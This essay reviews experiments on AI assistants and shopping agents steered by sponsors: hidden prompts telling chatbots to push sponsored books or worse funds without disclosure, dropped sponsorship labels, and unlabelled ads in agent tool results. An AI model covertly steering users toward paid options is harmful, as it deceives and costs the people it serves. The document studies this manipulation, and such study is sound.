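The flight experiments support the same conclusion. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interests, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. When they told it to act only in the website's interests, the rate was 47%, almost the same as its default.

Some models responded unexpectedly to these instructions. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, favoured the sponsor less whichever side it was told to serve. An honest operator would therefore have to test whether telling a model to put customers first works. Users have even less control over the model's role. Asking it to be an independent adviser was the least effective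 of the four requests, and made no difference to Google's gemma-4-E4B.

An assistant can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Suppose two pairs of headphones have equally good batteries. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, and the other has better sound. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, and the user truthfully chooses comfort. The sponsored pair looks like the right choice, even if the user cares most about sound.

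Li tested this with simulated shoppers and questions written by GPT-6 Sol. When the questions were neutral, a separate model chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). Mildly reminding GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from the sale changed none of these choices. When it was explicitly told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's, the rate rose to 70%. The model that made the final choice was not told who the sponsor was, so inspecting that step alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

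The mild reminder had no detectable effect on GPT-6 Sol, which is encouraging because the model is newer than any in the flight tests. But it only had to write a question, which gave it less opportunity to favour the sponsor than choosing a flight would have. The test was also small, and its invented products all followed one template.

### When an agent does the shopping

Qiu and Mei cite evidence that AI shopping agents tend to favour items the platform endorses but penalise items labelled "Sponsored". A label intended to protect human readers therefore seems to work on agents too, which gives sellers a reason to promote their products without a label.

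Research on the order of listings is less consistent. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that agents respond selectively to sellers' cues but strongly favour the first item. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that agents were less likely to inspect products placed low in a list, though the effect was smaller than it is for people. Position affected the final choice mainly when the agent did little reasoning. A paid position at the top of a list may therefore have the most influence on the cheap, fast agents that many people are likely to use.

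The way articles describe products also influences agents. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) tested 19 techniques from advertising and communication research in comparison articles like those an agent might read when asked for the best magnesium supplement. The techniques changed how all seven models, including GPT-5.4, ranked the products.

Some advertising reaches agents through the tools they use. *Ads for Agents* is a census from November 2026 of servers that supply such tools through the Model Context Protocol. Of the 101,363 servers that the researchers could examine, 579, or 0.57%, showed evidence of advertising. The count is a lower bound because many other servers require a login. It also doesn't measure how many people use each server, and a few popular servers could matter more than thousands of unused ones.

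The researchers identified 173 advertising networks that target agents. But on about half of the servers that returned advertisements, the company running the server had inserted them itself. Most were affiliate links, which earn that company a commission if someone buys through them. An affiliate link may be attached to a result that would have appeared anyway, so the commission may not have changed the advice. Directly sponsored items were much rarer, but they can change which products the agent sees and in what order.

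A paid message can become the agent's own finding in a few steps:

1. The user asks an agent to find a good calorie app.
2. The agent sends the request to a search tool.
3. The tool returns a list with a sponsored app at the top.
4. The model reads the list as text, along with any label, and writes an answer.
5. The user reads that the agent compared several apps and recommends this one.

A label on the tool's list helps the user only if the model repeats it, and only 9.3% of the advertisements in the census carried an explicit label. If models dropped labels as often as they left out sponsorship in the flight test, about 3 in every 100 advertisements they passed on would reach the user with a label. This is a rough guess, because a model may treat a label in a tool's results differently from an instruction from its operator.

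The links are little help either. About 65% hid their destination, often behind a redirect on the tool provider's website, so an agent would have to open the link to learn what it was recommending. A standard ad-blocker list matched only 4.5% of them.

*Ads for Agents* proposes that each paid item carry a separate record of its sponsor, the reason for its selection and its destination. The user's app would display this record whatever the model wrote, so the model could no longer drop the label. But tool providers would have to fill in the record, and they now leave most of their advertisements unlabelled.

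## How far sponsored AI advice changes what people choose

The most detailed evidence on whether people follow an AI system's advice when it favours a sponsor comes from Salvi and colleagues, who ran two preregistered book-choosing experiments with 2,012 people in January and February 2026. The participants lived in the United States and read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 well-rated Kindle books and chose one to receive after the study, so they had a reason to pick something they would enjoy.

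The researchers' software picked one in every five books at random and treated it as sponsored, though no publisher had paid for promotion. On average, the sponsored books therefore suited readers as well as the others did, and people uninfluenced by the sponsorship would choose one about 20% of the time. The flight-booking tests had no such baseline.

### Five versions of a bookshop

Salvi and colleagues compared five versions of the shop:

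- Search placement: an ordinary search page listed ten books at a time, with the two sponsored ones first.
- Chat placement: a chatbot showed five books in a row with the sponsored one first, and all five kept their catalogue descriptions.
- Active persuasion: the chatbot wrote its own description of each book. Its hidden instructions were to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products" and never to mention the sponsorship.
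- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot argued for the sponsored books as before, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had to promote the sponsored books without users noticing, and to keep all its descriptions about the same length.

Each chatbot user talked to one of five models, assigned at random: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235B or Gemini 3 Pro. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance differences in who took part.

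| Version | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 402 | 22.4% | 18.3–26.5% |
| Chat placement | 403 | 26.8% | 22.5–31.2% |
| Active persuasion | 404 | 61.2% | 56.4–65.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 400 | 55.5% | 50.6–60.4% |
| Concealed persuasion | 403 | 40.7% | 35.9–45.5% |

If sponsorship had no influence, about 20 of every 100 shoppers would pick a sponsored book. On the search page, 22 do. When a chatbot only puts the sponsored book first, 27 do, and when it argues for the book, 61 do. The arguments therefore win over 34 of the 73 shoppers who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book, or nearly half. About 56 shoppers still pick a sponsored book when there is a label and a warning, and 41 do when the chatbot conceals its persuasion.

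In the study's headline comparison, the rate nearly triples from search to active persuasion. But sponsorship barely worked on the study's search page, since 22.4% is too close to 20% to rule out chance. Real search advertising probably does better, or companies would not keep paying for it. Chat placement is a fairer comparison for active persuasion because shoppers used the same kind of chatbot and saw the sponsored book in the same position.

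Chat placement also did little better than search placement, and the 4.4-percentage-point difference could easily be due to chance. This is a problem for the simplest version of the claim about machine neutrality. If people trusted a chatbot's selection because they thought it had no stake, the first book in its row should have gained more than the first book on a search page. The chatbot's writing made the difference. The researchers did not vary what participants believed about the source, so the experiment can't show whether the same writing would have persuaded fewer people if they had thought a bookseller wrote it.

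The label's effect is less certain than the small difference suggests. Salvi and colleagues predicted that the label and warning would reduce how often people chose sponsored books, but the observed fall of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The researchers also ran the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the other three, so they did not randomly assign people between active persuasion with a label and without one. It is safer to conclude that most people in the labelled version still chose a sponsored book, at well over twice the rate expected by chance.

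### What the chatbots wrote

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers read samples of the conversations and listed eleven techniques, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. Three language models then checked every book description for each technique, and the researchers counted a technique only when all three models detected it.

The table covers the six most common techniques. The "gap" is the percentage-point difference, under active persuasion, between how often a chatbot used the technique on sponsored books and how often it did so on the others. The last column shows how much more likely a user was to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot used that technique entirely in the sponsor's favour than when it treated all the books alike.

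| Technique | Used more on | Gap | Link with choosing the sponsored book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional praise | Sponsored books | 96 | None detected |
| Tying the book to the user's stated tastes | Sponsored books | 65 | 12 points |
| Praise from critics or readers that the catalogue could not confirm | Sponsored books | 43 | None detected |
| Popularity as a reason to read the book | Sponsored books | 33 | None detected |
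| Caveats and warnings | Other books | 55 | 21 points |
| Flat, minimal descriptions | Other books | 42 | 19 points |

The two strongest predictors of what people chose both concern the rival books. For example, a chatbot might describe the sponsored thriller at length but dismiss another book as "a collection of cosmic horror short stories", or call a third entertaining but not for everyone. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Demonstrably false praise, such as an inflated reader rating, was rare, with a gap of only 3 points.

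This pattern could make the persuasion hard to notice, because someone on guard against a sales pitch will probably look for exaggerated praise, while a caveat about another book sounds like honest advice. A friend who recommends one novel and warns that another drags in the middle seems more trustworthy because of the warning.

However, these figures don't show that criticizing rival products works better than praising the sponsored one. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the shop, but the chatbot decided what to write in each conversation. If a user asks for a short, funny novel and the sponsored book is the only one of the five that fits, even an honest chatbot would add caveats to the other four, and the user would probably pick the sponsored book anyway. The caveats would then predict the choice without having caused it. Random sponsorship evens out such coincidences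 between versions of the shop, but not between individual conversations.

The comparison also reveals little about the effect of praise, because the chatbots praised the sponsored book in nearly every conversation, leaving almost none without praise for comparison. Praise could be essential and still show no link with the outcome. When the researchers added measures of style, such as length and how confident the writing sounded, none of the individual techniques remained statistically significant after correction. A firmer answer would need an experiment in which researchers randomly instruct some chatbots to use caveats and others not to.

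With the label, the chatbots used nearly the same techniques as before, but sometimes presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality. An instruction to avoid detection changed their behaviour more. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and the gap in personal appeals from 65 to 33. The chatbots therefore persuaded less when they were hiding it, and the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by about 20 points compared with active persuasion. An operator that wanted to stay unnoticed would lose some sales, though people still chose sponsored books at twice the rate expected by chance.

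All five models could sell sponsored books. Under active persuasion, the share of people who chose one ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, but with only about 80 people per model, the differences were not significant after correction. Claude had been among the models least willing to push an expensive sponsored flight, but the instruction to do so was mild, and following it cost the user hundreds of dollars. In the book study, the instruction was forceful and the sponsored books were as good as the others. The hidden instructions for the two unlabelled kinds of persuasion also told the models that participants had consented to deception. A model might be less cooperative with an operator that could not truthfully say this.

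### Whether people noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw all the books the system had shown them and marked the ones it seemed to favour.

| Version | Reported bias | Of the books they marked, share truly sponsored | Overall detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
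| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The overall score gives zero to everyone who reported no bias, so it is roughly the share of people who reported bias multiplied by the share of the books they marked that were sponsored. Under active persuasion, only 22.3% of people reported bias, but they were right about 80.1% of the books they marked, which gives an overall score of 17.9%. On the search page, people who reported bias did little better than guessing, which would be right about 20% of the time because one book in five was sponsored.

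Of 100 people who used the persuasive chatbot, 61 chose a sponsored book and 22 reported bias, so at least 39 chose a sponsored book without reporting bias. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, the equivalent figure was at least 26. Some people in both groups would have picked the same book anyway.

About 60% of participants who used the labelled version reported no bias, although they had read a warning and the sponsored books carried labels. They may still have seen the labels, since the question was about bias and a person could reasonably think that a shop which openly marks its promotions isn't biased. The researchers similarly suggest that participants registered the labels without connecting them to how the chatbot described the books.

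### Whether people valued what they chose

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people cared about the books they had chosen. Before they learned which books were sponsored, participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1. If the chatbot had merely pressured people into a choice, more of them should have taken the money.

The share of people who kept their book did not differ significantly between versions after correction. It was 33.1% with search placement, 30.3% with chat placement, and between 37.6% and 38.7% in the three persuasion versions. The researchers conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction.

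That conclusion seems too strong. About two-thirds of the people in the study preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, and in a pilot nearly everyone preferred $2. The test makes it unlikely that the persuaded shoppers valued their books much less than the other shoppers did. But it also suggests that few people in any version felt strongly about their choice, and a weak preference is presumably easier to change. The figures combine people who chose sponsored books with people who did not, so they don't directly show how much those who picked sponsored books valued them.

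The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions, by 3.2 points with chat placement, and by 1.2 points with search placement, though the search result could be due to chance. Only about 38% of people had kept their book to begin with, so a five-point drop was a larger fraction of that group. Under active persuasion, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book, or about one in six, now took the money, while five people switched from the money to the book.

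The drop was as large in the labelled version, although those participants had known about the promotion from the start. The researchers think people learned more from the debriefing than from the labels, because the debriefing described the study as one about manipulation by AI. Some participants may also have given up the book because they thought a manipulated person ought to react that way.

People rated their overall experience at 4.16 on a five-point scale with both the neutral chatbot and the persuasive one, compared with 3.85 for the search page. Whichever version they used, they were about equally confident that the book they chose would suit them. An operator could therefore redirect a large share of its customers' choices without seeing any change in satisfaction. This is one reason to be cautious about OpenAI's report that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer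 trust, even though the advertisements in ChatGPT are much milder.

### From the bookshop to real advertising

The study has four limits that matter for chatbots in use today. First, the stakes were low. Participants did not spend their own money, and every book came from lists of popular recent titles, so a wrong choice had little consequence for them. Someone buying a laptop or choosing a loan would probably compare prices and read reviews, but the researchers had asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere.

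Second, each person used the shop only once. With repeated use, people might come to trust the chatbot more, or they might start to doubt it after a few disappointing books.

Third, real advertisers pay to reach people who are likely to be interested, rather than customers chosen at random. Targeting could make persuasion more effective, because a book that suits the user would be easier for a chatbot to promote. However, a well-matched recommendation also does the user less harm.

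The fourth and most important limit is that the researchers instructed the chatbots to persuade, repeating the order several times in the hidden instructions. The large companies say they mainly sell labelled advertisements that are kept separate from the answer, a format that none of the five versions tests. Chat placement, the mildest chatbot version, had a small effect, but even there the sponsored book was part of the chatbot's own selection. The 61% figure therefore estimates what an operator could achieve by telling its model to sell, not what the advertisement below a ChatGPT answer achieves now.

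OpenAI's Sponsored Agents are closer to the labelled version, since users know that a business is behind the conversation and the AI can still argue for that business's products. Unlike in that version, though, users start the chat by clicking on an advertisement, so they have less reason to expect a balanced comparison with rival products.

### Two novels by the same author

An earlier experiment found a similar effect with an older model. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked people in the United Kingdom to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, which had similar prices and ratings on Amazon. Participants first spent up to ten minutes asking a shopping assistant about the books, and could earn a bonus by answering questions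 about their contents. The assistant ran on GPT-4 and had hidden instructions to favour one novel without lying. The researchers analysed the choices of 528 people.

About 36% of participants would have switched novels if the assistant had favoured the other one. This figure compares steering towards one novel with steering towards the other, so it is larger than the effect of steering compared with neutral advice. If half of the participants would choose each novel without steering, and the assistant is equally persuasive in both directions, 68% would choose the novel it favoured, 18 points more than with neutral advice. The assistant would then have persuaded 18 of every 50 people who would otherwise have chosen the other book, a smaller share than in the later study. The researchers had no neutral group, so they could not check these assumptions.

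Unlike a fixed advertisement, a sponsored chatbot can find a reason for a particular user to choose something outside their usual tastes. In one conversation, a user said they liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant acknowledged that this pointed towards *Kafka on the Shore*, a story with talking cats and fish that fall from the sky. But it had been instructed to favour *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story, and suggested that this might offer "a refreshing contrast" to the user's habits. When the user said they were open to new things, the assistant praised their "adventurous spirit" and recommended *Norwegian Wood* again.

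Werner and colleagues told participants in advance that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Even so, 39% did not notice the steering when asked. The share who did notice, 61%, was much larger than in the later bookshop study, probably because participants had only two books to compare, had been told about the seller, and could earn £2 for a correct answer. The assistant shifted the choices of both groups. The effect looked somewhat stronger among those who did not notice the steering, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

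Since the participants knew that the assistant worked for a seller, a belief that it had nothing to gain is unlikely to explain most of its influence. People in the labelled version of the bookshop were also told about the commercial interest, and the arguments still swayed them. However, Werner's participants did not buy or receive the novel they chose, so they had even less at stake than the e-book readers.

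Researchers have studied AI persuasion more often in politics than in shopping. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found that people who talked to a model with a partisan bias moved towards its opinions, even when they supported the opposing party. A preference between two unread novels should be easier to change than a political loyalty.

### Spending more on a T-shirt

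Sponsored advice can also affect how much people spend. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend. They randomly assigned participants to use ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget.

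People who used any of the three chatbots spent more than those who searched. The increase was largest with the steering version, averaging over €1, or about 7% of the budget. The products they bought had no better Amazon ratings than what the search group bought. But ratings are a rough measure of quality, and a shopper might reasonably pay more for a brand that fits well or lasts longer.

Zac and Gal give two explanations. Amazon's search tends to put best-sellers first, whereas the chatbots directed people towards well-known brands, which often cost more. The steering chatbot also used slightly warmer language. It told one person looking for a plain black T-shirt that paying a little more "might save you in the long run".

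ChatGPT and Gemini raised spending even though they had no instructions to do so and no brand had paid for promotion. A company that sells expensive clothes could therefore benefit from a chatbot's default behavior without buying advertising. To measure the added effect of sponsorship, researchers would have to compare the steering version with ordinary ChatGPT, because a comparison with search would also include the effect of that default behavior.

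Participants who used a chatbot reported less trust and found the task harder than those who searched, yet they spent more. The chatbots seem to have influenced people mainly by changing which products they saw, and a list can limit a shopper's choices even if the shopper doesn't trust it. This differs from the usual account of machine neutrality, in which people follow advice because they trust its source. Trust may still matter in other settings, since this experiment compared whole groups and did not test whether the more trusting shoppers spent more.

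### Favourable framing without a sponsor

AI can make a product look better without anyone intending it. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study of 70 people, some of whom read customer reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, while others read a language model's summaries of those reviews. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the original reviews.

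The university reports this as customers being "32% more likely" to buy, but the increase from 52% to 84% is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. Both figures overstate the effect of an ordinary summary, because the researchers deliberately chose summaries that had dramatically changed the tone of the original, for instance from negative to positive. Participants also only said what they would buy.

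Those examples were unusual in an earlier version of the research. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and used another model to classify each text as positive, neutral or negative. Negative reviews became positive summaries in only about 1% to 2% of cases. The most common change was from positive to neutral.

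In total, about 8% of GPT-3.5's summaries were more favourable than the review, and about 8% were less favourable. Errors like these would roughly cancel out across a whole shop, although they could still mislead the buyer of a particular headset. But if an operator kept the flattering summaries of its sponsors' products and rewrote the unflattering ones, the errors would favour the sponsors. Each customer would see an ordinary-looking summary of real reviews, and would have to read the originals to discover what it had left out.

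## Whether the belief in neutrality or the argument does the persuading

In the bookshop experiments, a chatbot that argued for sponsored products changed what many people chose. There are two main explanations. People may accept the recommendation because they think the machine is neutral and has nothing to gain from it. Or the chatbot may quickly and confidently give good reasons that would persuade people whoever gave them.

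If a chatbot persuades people because they think it is neutral, it should lose influence once they learn that its operator profits from the advice, and the same words should persuade less when people think a person wrote them. If its arguments are what persuade them, neither change should matter much.

In the bookshop study, a chatbot that only put the sponsored book first did little better than a search page, which suggests that the arguments do the persuading. But a belief in neutrality may also make those arguments more persuasive, because someone who thinks an adviser is neutral may be less inclined to look for flaws in what it says.

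### An investment with a wrong answer

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested what happens when people learn that someone profits from a chatbot's advice. Participants chose between two index funds. One was certain to leave them with less money, so choosing it was a mistake rather than a matter of taste.

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first decided how much to put into an index fund every period, from 15 to 100 units, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. Only after choosing the amount did investors see the two funds' exact fees:

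| Fund | Fee on each payment | Fee on the final value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 units | 9% |
| B | 6 units | 3% |

For an investor who pays in x units each period, a fund's final value is:

(x − fee on each payment) × (1 − fee on the final value) × growth of the index

Both funds follow the same index, so its rise or fall doesn't affect which fund is better. For someone who invests 40 units a period, the first two terms give 38 × 0.91 = 34.6 for fund A and 34 × 0.97 = 33.0 for fund B, so A is better. For someone who invests 100 units, they give 89.2 for A and 91.2 for B, so B is better. The funds are equally good at about 66.7 units, with A better for anyone who invests less and B for anyone who invests more.

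The fees look like a trade-off, so an adviser can make a plausible case for either fund by stressing the fee on which it is cheaper. Greubel and his colleagues compared investors who had no advice with investors who had one of three kinds of adviser:

- Neutral chatbot: an AI adviser built on GPT-5 mini, with no mention of anyone's financial interest.
- Bank chatbot: the same model, presented as a service from the investor's bank. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund.
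- Human adviser: another participant, who talked to the investor by text and earned £2.50 on the same terms.

A random draw decided which fund each adviser promoted. The chatbots had hidden instructions to steer investors subtly towards that fund if the investors seemed undecided or asked for a recommendation, and never to reveal that they were promoting it. The researchers supplied no sales arguments. They told investors with a bank chatbot or a human adviser that the bank or adviser would receive a bonus depending on the investor's choice, but not which fund would trigger it.

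### What the advisers achieved

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how that share changed with each kind of adviser. The last column is the second column minus the third, so a larger number means a more persuasive adviser.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference in percentage points |
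|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Human adviser, not a professional | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Among investors for whom fund B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only about 48% did when either chatbot promoted fund A.

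Greubel and colleagues expected the bank's financial interest to make investors more sceptical, but the bank chatbot was about as persuasive as the neutral one. When it promoted the worse fund, the share of investors who resisted and chose correctly was only 0.8 percentage points higher than with the neutral chatbot. The standard error is 4.0 points, so disclosing the bank's interest could have had a modest protective effect, helping up to about 9 in 100 investors, or could have done some harm.

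The bank chatbot was more persuasive than the human advisers. Compared with people advised by humans, those advised by the chatbot chose correctly 9.9 points more often when the adviser promoted the better fund and 13.6 points less often when it promoted the worse one. Both kinds of adviser had a disclosed financial interest, so the disclosure can't explain the gap.

The researchers ran the groups on different days, and the mix of participants differed between them. For example, 37% of those without advice came from Europe, compared with 54% of those with a human adviser. Adjusting for differences such as region, age and financial literacy barely changed the main results.

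### Reading the conversations

Greubel and colleagues then searched the transcripts for reasons the chatbots did better than the human advisers. Investors usually sent just one message to either kind of adviser, so the number of messages did not explain the difference. The arguments were also fairly similar. Both kinds of adviser usually recommended a fund clearly and argued from the fees, which came up in 91% of conversations with chatbots and 81% of those with people. The chatbots wrote longer and more analytical messages, but adjusting for such features of language did not shrink their lead.

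A broader measure accounted for more of the chatbots' lead. The researchers had GPT-5 mini read each conversation and rate the adviser's persuasiveness from 1 to 9, with instructions to ignore how the investor reacted. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the human advisers 4.73. In the 1,644 conversations with complete language data, the chatbots' success rate was 12.2 percentage points higher. That lead fell to 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when the researchers compared conversations with similar persuasiveness scores.

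This suggests that the chatbots argued better, but the evidence has weaknesses. A significant gap of 6.3 points remained when the researchers adjusted for features of language as well as the persuasiveness score. GPT-5 mini, which gave the scores, had also written the chatbots' advice and may rate its own style more highly, although ratings by a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. A single score for persuasiveness also does not show what made the advice persuasive.

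The larger problem is that every investor who read a chatbot's advice also knew it came from a machine, and the researchers acknowledge that this knowledge alone might explain part of the lead.

About 200 investors received advice from people who listed their job as financial adviser. These professionals were better than the other human advisers at selling the worse fund. Investors knew that both groups were human and could earn a bonus, so the difference probably came from the professionals' skill or credentials. The evidence for this difference is weak because the sample was small.

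### The same words under different names

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested the effect of the label separately from that of the message in an experiment with 1,601 people in the United States. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

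The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support was 1.04 points lower with the AI label than with the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points lower to 0.80 points higher. If people had found the argument more convincing because it came from a machine, the AI label should have produced more support. The data rule out all but a very small advantage. Most participants believed the label, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

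Conversations have given similar results. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which people discussed a false or unsupported belief with ChatGPT. To test whether ChatGPT persuades people because it seems especially knowledgeable or neutral, Goel and her colleagues told participants that they were talking to ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. People became less certain of their beliefs whichever source they were told they had. Believing that the source was a human expert increased the effect, but believing that it was ChatGPT did not.

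Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an AI label on a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points with the label and by 12.6 points without it, although nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it. They also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, and ruled out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

Some studies have found that an AI label makes a message less convincing. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another experiment, revealing that an AI had written some advice made the source seem less competent but did not change whether people intended to use the advice.

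A human label can make bad reasoning seem more logical. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated how logical they found comments, some of which contained fallacies. Among participants who correctly identified the label, the fallacious comments scored an average of 3.35 when credited to a human, 2.48 when credited to an AI and 2.35 with no label. The label made less difference to comments with sound reasoning. This may partly explain why Gallegos and colleagues found so little effect, since their message was a polished argument that cited evidence and experts.

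These studies are evidence against the idea that people find a message more persuasive simply because a machine wrote it. But none of them compared a machine with a salesperson on commission, where perceived neutrality should help the machine most.

### Different words from an unidentified source

The opposite approach is to compare AI and human persuaders without telling people which they have. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who argued for an assigned answer that was sometimes wrong. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. The researchers told quiz takers only that their partner could be a human or an AI and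 might not be helpful.

| Partner's task | Followed Claude | Followed a person | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Argue for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |

Claude was more persuasive even though nobody had told quiz takers that it was a machine. Its lead of 10.3 points when arguing for wrong answers is not far below the bank chatbot's 13.6-point lead over human advisers. The tasks differed too much for a precise comparison, but an AI can evidently gain a lead of roughly this size without being labelled as an AI.

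The researchers tried to disguise Claude by telling it to write casually and make occasional typing errors, but quiz takers may still have guessed that it was a machine. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and a long, fluent message that arrives within seconds may well raise suspicion.

Part of Claude's advantage seems to have come from sounding certain. It used more words such as "completely" and "absolutely", and in a statistical model these accounted for about 1.5 points of its lead. This is a correlation, so the words may stand in for something else about Claude's writing. A confident style can persuade people even if the chatbot's reasons are poor and nobody thinks it is neutral.

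In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 outperformed the earlier human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each further question. After quiz takers had remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate at which they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. A similar experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

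Experiments by Jones and colleagues also suggest that what an AI writes matters more than the fact that it is an AI. Conversations with an AI were substantially more persuasive than bare hints, such as a line stating that the AI assistant gave A as the correct answer. If people mainly deferred to machines, the hints should have worked nearly as well. However, the AI could also flatter people in conversation, which a bare hint can't do, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success in these experiments.

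### Making the machine seem biased

The evidence so far suggests that a chatbot's arguments persuade people more than their belief in its neutrality does. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side, because it directly changed people's belief in a chatbot's neutrality. In this preregistered experiment, 2,144 people in the United States discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, such as the idea that a government in financial difficulty must cut its spending just as a household would. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade each person of the view that most academic economists hold, without inventing evidence.

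Before the conversation, some participants saw no information about bias, while others saw one of three notices. The first said that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts. The second warned that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party the participant opposed. The third added facts about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, along with a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

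| Notice before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Leans towards the other party | 0.93 |
| Leans towards the other party, with details about Altman | 0.86 |

The most detailed warning reduced persuasion by 28%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 40%. It also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general notice about bias had no detectable effect.

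The transcripts suggest that the warning worked by making people trust the chatbot less and test its arguments harder. People who had read the most detailed version wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they dismissed the chatbot or stopped paying attention. This fits the idea that perceived neutrality and argument work together.

Belief in neutrality therefore matters, but about 72% of the persuasive effect remained even after the most detailed warning. A warning about commercial bias may reduce persuasion by even less. People can feel that their own side is threatened when they learn that a chatbot leans towards the party they oppose, but few feel that way about the maker of a calorie app.

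Sales research provides more direct evidence of a commercial effect. Hwang, Lee and Yoon found that information about the company made an AI sales assistant seem less credible, while the bank chatbot studied by Greubel and colleagues remained just as influential. These results may be compatible, because the first study measured how credible the messages seemed and the second measured choices. An investor may trust a chatbot a little less and still follow its advice because its point about the fees sounds right and they have no better argument.

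The wording of a disclosure may also matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison's effective warnings told people which way the chatbot leaned, while their general notice did not. The investors likewise knew that the bank had an interest, but not in which fund. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its influence, although an AI label had not. But specific wording is not always enough. The labels in the bookshop marked the exact books the chatbot was promoting, and most people still chose one.

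### Why a failed disclosure does not settle the question

People may follow a chatbot just as often after learning of a financial interest either because its perceived neutrality never mattered to them or because they still believe it is neutral. An investor could accept that the bank earns a bonus and still think that its chatbot impartially works out which fund is better. Similarly, people know that banks profit from mortgages but trust the mortgage calculators on their websites. Greubel and colleagues did not report whether investors thought the bank chatbot was less neutral, so either explanation could account for its undiminished influence.

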